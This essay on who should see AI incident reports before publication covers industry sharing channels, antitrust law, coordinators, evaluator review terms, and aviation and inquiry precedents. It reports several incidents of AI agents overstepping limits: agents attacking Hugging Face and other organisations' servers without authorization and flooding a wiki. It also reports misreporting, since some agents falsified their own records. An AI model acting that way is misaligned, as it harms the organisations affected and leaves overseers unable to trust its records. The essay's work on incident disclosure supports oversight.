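One reported use of the channel also has a commercial benefit. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Forum's director told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), so there is a safety reason to stop it, but stopping it also protects the three companies' sales. Rules that allow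 only "safety" uses will not always separate the two motives.

xAI is outside the Forum, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, a developer that finds a weakness common to the whole industry has to contact the non-members itself.

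### Competition law and the 2015 Act

Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, forbids rivals to coordinate in ways that reduce competition. A note telling a rival to check its test network is unlikely to do that. The legal risk grows if the note mentions prices, customers or launch dates, or if the recipients agree on a joint response, such as delaying their releases. A developer therefore has both legal and commercial reasons to keep the note short.

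The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure that members comply with antitrust law. But Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests some uncertainty remains. He also wanted clarity on when information that a company volunteers to a government agency could become public.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). This would probably cover sharing the internet addresses from which an AI agent attacked a server, but it might not cover sharing an analysis of why the agent ignored its instructions.

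Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them.

The Act's protections first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that they would expire again on 11 December. Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

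The House of Representatives has included that extension and a legal definition of AI in its version of the annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate had not started debating the bill on the floor by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal that does not also restrict government pressure on social media companies.

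A lapse may do less damage than its critics fear, at least among companies that already share. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. AI developers are still building their sharing channels, so they may be more like the organisations that had yet to start. None of this should delay a call to the hospital supplier, which doesn't compete with the developer.

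### Operators of critical infrastructure

Hospitals, banks, and power and water companies can use an early warning to search their logs, disconnect an exposed system or put more staff on duty. They have a strong claim to one if they run the same software as the victim, but otherwise there may be nothing for them to do, however important they are.

Meserole warned Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government often have weak defences and outdated procedures. They may need a warning more than a large bank does, but be less able to act on a technical note. A useful warning to a small hospital would name the product and the setting to change, and give a phone number for help.

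Early warnings tend to reach large organisations first. Citing Politico, heise online's *Anthropic: AI security model only for the USA?* reports that after Anthropic introduced Mythos, US officials called the heads of systemically important banks to a crisis meeting about its dangers. Such a meeting is quick to arrange because there are few of these banks and officials know whom to call, but reaching thousands of small operators takes an existing network. Meserole recommends building on the groups that companies in the same industry already use to share security warnings.

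An operator might use early access to drop a supplier before its competitors learn of the problem, or to trade the supplier's shares. The developer shared the report with too few recipients if attackers or another stray agent later harm an operator outside the group through a weakness that recipients had already fixed. It shared the report with too many if most of them had nothing to check or change.

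### Security firms and suppliers

A security firm can protect many organisations that the developer could never identify. If its engineers know what an agent's activity looks like, they can add a detection rule to their product, and thousands of customers may have it within hours. In the hospital example, such a rule could protect other suppliers that use the same ordering software.

However, the protection covers only the firm's customers, and the firm has an obvious interest in advertising it. Software makers have run early-warning programmes for security firms for years, and some of those programmes have leaked. It is a warning sign if a firm had a marketing campaign ready by the day of publication but no detection rule, or if it kept the rule for paying customers after the embargo ended.

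Among companies that were not victims, software suppliers often have the best claim to see a report early. If an AI agent got in through a flaw in ordering software, only the software's maker can properly fix the flaw, and every customer is exposed until it does.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can act even faster in some cases. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for sharing news of dangerous AI abilities, notes that these companies can refuse to host a model or disable an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm.

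Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and also develop AI models, so a warning meant for one of their cloud businesses could reach a model team that competes with the AI company that sent it. The AI company should address the warning to the security staff who can block the agent, and ask them not to share it with the model team. A supplier can also use early access to protect its reputation, preparing a statement that blames the AI company while customers wait for a repair. Early access achieved little if, by the time of publication, the supplier had neither repaired the flaw nor blocked the agent and had no good reason for the delay.

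### Independent evaluators

Evaluators can find mistakes in the developer's account of an incident, which is a good reason to give them the evidence before the full report comes out. METR and Redwood Research, for example, disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators usually can't stop an incident, so they seldom need the first notice unless they are running similar tests themselves.

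Evaluators also have their own interests. An evaluator may want the prestige of publishing first, or hope that the developer will hire it again. The hope of being rehired is harder to detect, because a report that is too gentle looks much like a report on a company that behaved well. An evaluator that has reviewed several incidents without ever disagreeing with the developer deserves a closer look. So does an arrangement that prevents the evaluator from publishing its findings, though the evaluator may have duties to the people named in its report before it publishes.

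Some evaluators may soon learn of incidents without anyone choosing to tell them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees. A developer that grants such access has in effect chosen an early reader months before the incident. The evaluator's contract should therefore specify whom the evaluator may tell, and what happens if the evaluator thinks the company is keeping an incident from a victim.

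Researchers without a contract can be just as useful. Two outsiders found the posts OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up a clear channel for independent researchers to report dangerous capabilities, and the same channel could receive reports of stray agents. A researcher who finds part of an incident has a fair claim to hear from the developer before publication, if only so the two can compare evidence.

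### How Anthropic chose partners for Mythos

Through Project Glasswing, the developer of Mythos gave chosen partners early access so they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to heise online, the inner circle included 12 technology companies, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations also got access.

It makes sense to choose companies whose software many people use, because one fix by Apple can protect every owner of the same device. Meserole describes Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as efforts to help trusted security specialists and the defenders of critical infrastructure. But Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations, so outsiders could not compare the full list with that aim or see which industries it left out.

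AI researchers and politicians quoted by Politico were worried about private companies alone deciding whom to trust with a model like Mythos. Governments that didn't get access also complained. A company without access could have had a different objection, that a competitor with the model could fix its products first and advertise them as safer.

Aspen Digital, part of the US think tank the Aspen Institute, published a proposal called "Responsible Advanced Access", which would have public rules, rather than developers' private choices, determine who gets early access. The proposal describes three risks of letting each developer choose. Whole sectors may go unprotected, because no company knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on. Excluded companies may suspect favouritism and lose business to those with access. Developers may also release powerful tools faster than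 defenders can use them, which creates more problems than it solves.

Under the proposal, a public framework would have to settle five things:

1. who is eligible, and how to apply;
2. what participants must do in return, such as keeping the model secure and sharing what they learn;
3. who gets access first, and how the group grows;
4. which body brings the participants together;
5. what counts as misuse, who enforces the rules, and what the penalties are.

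The eligibility rule would favour organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology makes them likely to find something important. All four authors work for Comcast, which runs communications networks and would probably qualify. A small software company might have proposed a different rule, though the authors' argument may be right.

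That rule would also work badly for incident reports, where an organization's exposure matters more than its size. A volunteer wiki would never qualify as nationally important, and the hospital supplier might not either, yet both could need a warning within hours.

Publishing the criteria in advance would work well for incidents. A developer could invite organisations to register, name a contact who answers at weekends, and list the software they run. When an agent exploits a particular ordering system, staff could then warn only the registered users of that system. The developer would have to protect the list, because it would show attackers which organisations run which software.

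### Sharing through a coordinator

A developer could also let a coordinator decide who sees a report early. O'Brien and colleagues describe the most detailed version, which they developed using interviews with 66 experts. They borrowed the idea from software security, where an independent body often reports a flaw to the companies that can fix it.

The process starts with a *finder*, such as a developer or an outside researcher, who has evidence that a model can do something dangerous. The finder tells the model's developer and a coordinator, ideally a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports by importance and assigns the serious ones to *defenders*, mainly government agencies responsible for that type of danger. It would also convene a working group for the most serious reports.

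The defenders then try to reduce the risk before the public learns of the capability. For example, if a model were very good at breaking into power grids, an agency could check how vulnerable the grid was, other developers could test whether their models had the same ability, and security companies could use the model to find and fix flaws.

O'Brien and colleagues explain that this secrecy helps only if hostile actors don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. If the danger is that people lose control of the model, the developer must also be able to contain it. An incident often breaks these conditions, because the agent has already escaped and the victim may have told the public, as Hugging Face did.

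The proposal would therefore need several changes to work for incidents. The middle column shows the original design, and the right-hand column lists possible changes.

| Decision | Dangerous capability | Incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who raises the alarm | Someone who knows which model is involved | Possibly a victim who doesn't know whose agent it is |
| Who hears first | The developer and the coordinator | The affected party, as soon as anyone identifies it |
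| What makes a report urgent | How much harm the capability could do | Whether someone can still limit the harm, and how quickly |
| Who hears next | The agency responsible for that danger | Anyone with the same weakness, whatever their size |
| How long the secrecy lasts | As long as possible, to give defenders time | Until a repair or a fixed date, whichever comes first |

The most useful addition would be a way to find out whose agent is responsible. The moderator of the German wiki who noticed thousands of strange posts had no obvious company to contact. A coordinator could have sent samples to every frontier developer and asked each one to search its logs. This would work only if developers were required to answer, because the responsible company might prefer to stay silent.

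Companies should not wait for the coordinator before warning those affected. O'Brien and colleagues intend their process as a minimum that leaves companies free to share directly, and a developer that knows its agent is inside a hospital supplier's system should phone the supplier before filling in a form. Their proposal covers only US companies, law and government, according to the summary of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, so a coordinator that handled incidents would also need contacts abroad.

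O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies afraid of being punished for not reporting may report too much and swamp the coordinator. Developers would have to mark any report that still needed action from an outsider, so that urgent ones didn't get lost.

No body yet decides which companies and outside experts see AI incident reports early, but the industry is planning one that might. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is provisionally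 called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves.

According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's article, the plan includes rules for how developers report safety and security incidents and a system for accrediting auditors. Nothing in the published plan makes the authority responsible for receiving reports and deciding who else should see them. If the authority took on that role, companies that cause incidents would oversee the body that decides who hears about those incidents. A coordinator with independent staff and the power to warn victims without the developer's consent would be easier to trust.

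The authority may also leave out companies that need its warnings. 李 reports that the organisers don't expect to include Meta or many makers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry also fear the authority will become a barrier to competitors, according to the same report. Membership rules were still undecided in September. Meta might not join even if invited, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. A developer could still warn Meta through the Frontier Model Forum, to which Meta belongs, but would need direct contacts at xAI and at the makers of open models.

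## Letting the people concerned read a report before it is published

Some early readers see a draft because it is about them and they are expected to catch its mistakes, not because they have something to repair or someone to warn. A developer may read an evaluator's draft, an affected party may read the developer's draft, and a person whom the report criticises may get a chance to respond before publication.

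### Being told, commenting and blocking

People who ask to "review" a draft can mean three different things. With a *right to be told*, they learn what the report will contain before publication, but the writer doesn't have to consider their objections. With a *right to comment*, the writer must give them time to object and must consider what they send. With a *right to block*, they can stop all or part of the report from being published.

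In the hospital example, the supplier receives the draft full report eight days before publication. A right to be told would let the supplier prepare its staff for customers' questions. A right to comment would let it point out that the agent changed more orders than the developer had counted. A right to block would let it keep the orders out of the report.

A right to redact, or remove passages, is a partial right to block publication, and its strength depends on what the company is allowed to remove. A company that can remove only passwords has little influence over the findings, but one that can remove anything not already public could remove most of them.

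### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about how the company under investigation took part in the editing. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, under an agreement reached on 29 July.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had requested one of them, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a reasonable question, though the answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about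 $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. In principle, this was close to a right to block publication. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about the removal. A statement on the first page says that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions.

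The marked removals include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also cited intellectual property in limiting the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the omitted quotations and marked the paraphrases.

The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The report doesn't list these edits, so outsiders can't tell whether a change of emphasis made a passage clearer or just kinder to OpenAI. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR says these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stand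 by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is good evidence that investigators have an incentive to soften a report, but it doesn't show how much that incentive affected this one.

The exchanges also made the report more accurate. The investigators submitted their first draft on 1 August and warned that they could not draw confident conclusions from their data. In their second version, on 7 August, they warned that about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI probably covered a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and supplied a much fuller set. The investigators then discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also learned that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name.

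They submitted the expanded report on 19 August and published it on 26 August, 25 days after the first draft. They spent most of the first 18 days collecting and analysing more evidence, so the final review delayed publication by about a week.

OpenAI read several drafts of the METR and Redwood report, and its own report drew partly on the investigation, but METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Both reports were published on the same day, which at least let readers compare them. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the specific instructions its researchers had given the agents. The METR and Redwood report describes those instructions in general terms.

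An earlier agreement gave OpenAI more power. METR (2025) reviewed the company's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, under a non-disclosure agreement that required METR to submit its post for OpenAI's "review and approval". METR disclosed this at the top of the post. The 2026 terms were an improvement, because OpenAI could insist on removing a passage only if it contained non-public information. But an investigation inside a company consists largely of non-public information, so the improvement depended a lot on OpenAI's restraint.

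### What an evaluator could publish

The Hugging Face investigation was an example of an *embedded assessment*, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare four ways of publishing the results:

1. Publish nothing, so the public doesn't even know that an assessment took place.
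2. Publish a statement naming the developer and giving the purpose and dates, without any findings.
3. Publish a summary of the findings, recommendations, access and limitations.
4. Publish a detailed report that also explains the methods, evidence and reasoning.

Publishing less makes a developer more willing to take part, but it gives the public less to check. A bare statement that an assessment took place can mislead, because readers may assume the developer passed. A summary gives the developer and evaluator more to argue over, since they must decide which findings are important enough to include. Charnock and colleagues give the example of pressure to leave out a near-miss because nobody was hurt, even though it revealed a serious weakness.

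They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator would keep editorial control. Redactions could follow a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which allows them for information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to other parties. A developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions, and could publish unresolved disagreements alongside the report.

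"Commercially sensitive" is the ground for redaction most open to abuse, because a company could argue that almost any account of a failure would help its competitors. Requiring the evaluator to say whether a redaction matters is a useful check, since a company that stretches the definition has to accept a public note that something important is missing.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an *exit clause*, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a nervous company to allow a first assessment, and using it would at least attract attention. But they don't recommend it, and they want guarantees that developers can't block publication. An exit clause would be especially risky for an incident report because the blocked findings might include something an affected party needs. If a developer insists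 on one, the contract should still let the evaluator warn affected parties of any danger to them.

Readers may not be able to tell what a report leaves out, even when its publisher has editorial control. METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and did not need their approval to publish. Charnock and colleagues note that the report omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

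### When the writer refuses to show the draft

OpenAI said it could not respond to the claims about the German wiki because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their findings, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. Only OpenAI's account of the refusal is public.

Gizmodo points out that news organisations don't normally hand over a full article before publication. If OpenAI already knew about the incident, as Reuters reported, it was asking to see what Reuters would publish, not to learn what its agents had done.

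Journalists normally put specific claims to the people they are writing about and invite a response. This lets them comment on the facts without giving them a chance to negotiate the tone or publish their own version first. OpenAI could have denied the claim about its legal team when asked directly, without seeing the article.

If the danger is continuing, researchers who find evidence of an incident also have a duty to tell the developer which systems its agents are using, so that it can stop the agents. They can do this the same day without sharing their draft, and they remain free to judge the developer's conduct.

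### What affected parties can correct, and whether to name them

The developer has records of what its agent tried to do, but the affected party often knows things the developer can't see, such as which files changed, which customers noticed and what the repair cost. Hugging Face's technical account, published four weeks before OpenAI's full report, contained lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, and Forlini found OpenAI's report noticeably less technical. A developer that lets the affected party comment on the description of the damage will probably publish a more accurate report.

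However, the affected party can correct the report only if it knows about it. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on the 27th and published on the 30th. That left three days before publication, but Anthropic says it could reach only two of the organisations. A developer in that position could publish on time, say that one organisation had not responded, and promise to correct the report if it does.

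Anthropic did not name the three organisations, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* noted. Anthropic also left their names out of its October report, partly because they had asked it to. In effect, each organisation could block the use of its name but not the report's publication. METR and Redwood similarly left out search terms that would have identified outside services not yet publicly linked to the Hugging Face incident.

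Leaving the affected organisation unnamed is a sensible default, because readers can usually judge a developer's conduct without knowing whose server its agent entered. Naming an organisation before it has repaired a weakness could attract attackers. It could also punish the organisation for something it didn't cause, and make others less willing to cooperate.

Anonymity also has drawbacks. Customers of an unnamed company don't know to check their own records, and journalists can't ask the company whether the developer's account is accurate. Anonymity can also help the developer avoid publicity and the affected organisation hide poor security. An organisation should therefore be able to stay anonymous only if it warns any customers who need to act. Public bodies have a weaker claim to anonymity, because citizens can't easily take their tax records or visa applications elsewhere, but they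 may still need a short period to repair a weakness before the report names them.

When a developer withholds an organisation's name, it can still say what type of organisation it is, what kind of data was involved and whether the organisation has warned its customers. It should also say whether the organisation asked not to be named or the developer made that decision itself, because readers may reasonably trust one explanation more than the other.

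### How air accident investigators handle drafts

Air accident investigators have a formal way to deal with companies and governments that know a lot about an accident but may also be to blame. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, maintains the international rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation.

The country leading an investigation must send its draft final report to the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured, and to any others that took part in the investigation. They have 60 days to send "significant and substantiated comments". The lead country must include the substance of those comments in its report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach them. If no comments arrive in time, it publishes the report unless the countries have agreed to an extension. The Annex also recommends letting the airline and manufacturer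 comment through their governments.

The other countries cannot veto the report, but each can make its disagreement visible. They may not circulate the draft without the lead country's consent. The Annex sets no penalty, so enforcement depends on national law.

The arrangement can still fail. After the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human factors, such as how the crew responded. In December 2022 the NTSB published its comments itself because, it said, the final report linked only to an outdated version of them. Anyone with a right to comment on an AI incident report should likewise be free to publish their comments once the report is out.

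For accidents in the United States, the NTSB involves companies much earlier, through its *party system*. An airline or manufacturer can become a party if it has technical staff who can help gather and check the facts, but lawyers and insurers can't represent it. Parties may propose findings to the Board, but they don't take part in the NTSB's analysis or write its report. They also sign an agreement not to release investigative information without permission.

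Boeing broke that agreement in June 2024, according to the NTSB, which was investigating the panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that January. At a press briefing, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information and discussed possible causes. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning other participants at the August hearing. It also said it would tell the Justice Department about the disclosures. Boeing apologised. In 2018, the NTSB had removed Tesla as a party to a crash investigation for releasing information early.

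These penalties work because companies want a place in the NTSB's investigations, and a company that loses its place can't stop the investigation, since the NTSB can legally demand evidence. In the METR and Redwood investigation, OpenAI held the evidence and could have stopped inviting the investigators back, while they had no access to take away from OpenAI. A party system for AI incidents would therefore be unenforceable unless the investigator had legal powers.

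### How British inquiries warn the people they criticise

The UK's Inquiry Rules 2006, which govern public inquiries set up under the Inquiries Act 2005, treat the right to comment on a report separately from the right to be told about it. Under rule 13, an inquiry can't publish explicit or significant criticism of a person unless the chair has sent that person a warning letter and allowed a reasonable opportunity to respond. The letter describes the proposed criticism and the evidence for it, so the person can answer without seeing the whole draft.

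Under Rule 17, the chair must give each *core participant* a copy of the finished report before it is published. A core participant is a person or organisation with a formal role in the inquiry because of its close interest in the events. Core participants must keep the contents confidential. They can prepare for publication but have no right to reopen the findings. The rule sets no minimum time between sharing the report and publishing it.

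The rules set no fine for a leak, but a chair can impose a restriction order and refer a breach of it to the High Court. Newspapers still reported the main findings of the first Grenfell Tower fire report in October 2019, after core participants had received their copies but before official publication.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Early reader | Power over the report | Time allowed | Penalty for a breach |
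| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood, 2026 | OpenAI | Comment; remove non-public information | No published limit; OpenAI took one to five days per round | None published |
| Embedded assessments, as Charnock and colleagues propose | The developer | Correct facts; redact on narrow grounds | Limited, but with no set number of days | None specified |
| ICAO Annex 13 | Countries with a stake in the accident | Comment, with the comments included or attached | 60 days | Left to national law |
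| NTSB party system | Companies and others that can help | Check facts; propose findings | Until the Board considers its report | Loss of access or party status |
| UK warning letter | A person facing criticism | Respond to the criticism | A "reasonable opportunity" | Depends on confidentiality law and any court order |
| UK advance copy | Core participants | None | Set by the chair | Possible High Court action if the chair has made a restriction order |

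Warning letters suit AI incident reports well. If a draft report says that a testing contractor ignored an alert, the contractor should see that passage and the evidence for it. It doesn't need to read about the hospital supplier's security or the developer's other failures. This gives the contractor a fair chance to answer and limits what could leak.

### Accuracy, delay and softened findings

A comment period is worthwhile if the people reading the draft know facts the writer lacks and can supply them quickly. Sixty days may suit an air accident report that takes a year, but an AI developer could release a new model in that time. Responses can also delay a report, as they have in Britain. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war held its last public hearings in 2011 and reported in 2016, partly because it let people respond to criticism. In 2014, a House of Lords committee recommended a more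 flexible approach to replace the rules on warning letters, which inquiries send to people they may criticise.

A first notice should go out without a comment period, even if the affected party would dispute some of the details.

It is harder to tell how much comments soften findings. No published study appears to have measured this for AI incident reports. In aviation, the research organisation RAND examined the NTSB's party system in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) and warned of a conflict of interest, because the companies helping an investigation are often the ones that victims' families later sue. The warning was about the system's design, and RAND did not measure how often companies had changed a finding.

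Outsiders can still look for signs of undue influence:

- **Unexplained changes.** A criticism disappears or becomes vaguer after its subject reads the draft, and the writer can't point to new evidence.
- **Undisclosed vetoes.** The published report doesn't mention that someone had the power to block or redact it, or doesn't mark what they removed.
- **Missed dates.** The writer postpones publication soon after the developer sees the findings, without giving a reason.

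Each sign can have an innocent explanation. METR and Redwood planned a two-day visit, but their report came almost four weeks later, mainly because they needed better data. They published the date of each draft and each round of comments, so readers can check that explanation. They did not publish the drafts, which would have shown how the wording changed but also revealed the information OpenAI had removed.

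A practical compromise would be for the writer to keep a log of who asked for each substantive change, why, and whether the report changed as a result. An independent person could compare the log with the drafts and publish a short statement on whether the changes affected the findings.

If a developer is mostly correcting mistakes, some of its corrections should make it look worse, so a log in which every correction favours the company that requested it deserves a closer look. OpenAI's response to the METR and Redwood drafts made it look worse in at least one respect, since the extra transcripts it supplied revealed that its agents had falsified records.

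## What staged release did for software flaws

Software companies have decades of experience telling some people about a danger before others. Research on this practice has measured some of the benefits and harms of an embargo, though none of it concerns AI incidents.

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's supplier privately. The supplier prepares a fix under embargo, sometimes with a few other companies that have to build it into their own products. The supplier then releases the fix and publishes a description of the flaw. Many finders set a deadline for publication so that the supplier can't stall. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US coordinator, normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero research team after 90. In *full disclosure*, the finder tells everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists.

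### Publicity and the speed of repairs

An embargo gives a supplier time to fix a flaw, but it also removes some of the pressure to hurry. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated this effect using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that, at any given moment, a supplier that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Suppliers also responded faster to severe flaws.

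This result depends on statistical adjustments. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared, and the unadjusted curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. One possible reason is that finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and suppliers fix those first, which would make secrecy seem to produce faster fixes than it does. The adjusted estimate is more convincing, but it describes an industry that had barely begun to use automatic updates.

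A publication deadline restores some of the pressure on suppliers. But OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it finds in other people's software, sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI usually waits for the supplier's consent before publishing, but it can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, or the supplier doesn't respond or is unlikely to act. A supplier therefore knows that OpenAI might publish but doesn't know when.

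### Attacks after limited and full disclosure

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. But when a supplier fixed a flaw that had not been public, attacks jumped before gradually declining, probably because a fix shows attackers which part of the program changed, so they can work out the flaw. Users are safe only once they install the fix, which can be long after the embargo ends.

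That study used honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up to record attacks. Later work used about 2.4 billion alerts from real companies, supplied by their security firm, SecureWorks. The companies' intrusion detection systems had raised the alerts in 2006 and 2007 by comparing network traffic with *signatures*, patterns associated with known flaws.

In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) used the alerts to study flaws that finders had sold to two programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative. The programmes gave their subscribers early protection, so these flaws went through a staged release with paid advance access. Only 345 of the 13,249 flaws published in those two years took this route.

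The researchers could match 1,252 flaws to signatures and full records, and attackers exploited 153 of them. Selling a flaw to a programme made no clear difference to whether attackers ever exploited it, but it did seem to delay attacks. In the first week after publication, the estimated risk of a first attack on a flaw sold to a programme was about a quarter of the risk for other flaws. That estimate is shaky because attackers exploited only 39 flaws that quickly. There is firmer evidence that flaws from the programmes produced fewer alerts a day, about 28% fewer after adjusting for severity and other features.

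In the journal version of the study, published in 2012, Ransbotham and colleagues also found a lower risk of exploitation, which they hadn't found in their earlier analysis. Both versions cover two years of alerts, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected and analysed the data.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, directly compared full and limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the 960 firms studied. They also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. In an LSE Business Review article, the researchers suggest that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier. They caution that the result doesn't show that limited disclosure is better. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of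 Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure.

| Study | What it compared | Timing of attacks | Amount of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006 | Flaws before and after publication and repair | A jump after the repair of a secret flaw | Falls rapidly after publication |
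| Ransbotham and colleagues, 2008 | Flaws sold to the two programmes, and all others | Later, on weak evidence | About 28% fewer alerts a day |
| Ransbotham and colleagues, 2012 | The same | Slower spread | Fewer attempts and a lower risk |
| Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013 | Immediate disclosure, and other routes | Sooner after immediate disclosure | Slightly fewer after immediate disclosure |
| Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015 | Full and limited disclosure | Sooner to start and sooner to end after full disclosure | About the same |

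Some of these conflicts are smaller than they look. The 2006 study tracked attacks as flaws became public, while the later studies compared flaws disclosed in different ways. Attacks can fall after publication and still come sooner than they would have under limited disclosure. The 2008 and 2012 comparisons also grouped fully disclosed flaws with those that ordinary coordinators had handled, so they can't show how a coordinator compares with full disclosure.

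The comparison is also biased in favour of the paid programmes. As Ransbotham and colleagues point out, many of the other flaws became known only because attackers were already using them. Those flaws would have produced more attacks however the finder had released them. The researchers adjusted for each flaw's type and severity, but they couldn't fully adjust for the attackers' head start.

Agreement among the four later papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on alerts from the same period and probably from the same security firm. The safest conclusion is that full disclosure makes attacks happen sooner, but it is unclear whether it increases the total number of attacks.

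Ransbotham and colleagues estimated that the risk of attack in the first week after a flaw was published was more than five times as high if a signature for detecting attacks on it was already available. They see this as a sign that attackers study signatures to learn how a flaw works. But a detection system can't raise an alert without a signature, so early attacks on other flaws may have gone unseen. If their explanation is right, a security firm that is warned early can reveal how a flaw works just by releasing a signature to protect its customers, without breaking any promise.

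### What happens when someone sells early notice

Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, modelled a company that buys information about flaws and sells early protection to subscribers. They compared it with a public coordinator that pays finders nothing and warns all users.

More people look for flaws if someone will pay for them. But a subscription is worth more when everyone without one is in greater danger. A company that only wants to maximise profit therefore has a reason to let information reach attackers while its subscribers are protected. Once Kannan and Telang include that incentive, the unregulated market almost always does worse than the public coordinator. If the company can't leak, or chooses not to, the market improves social welfare.

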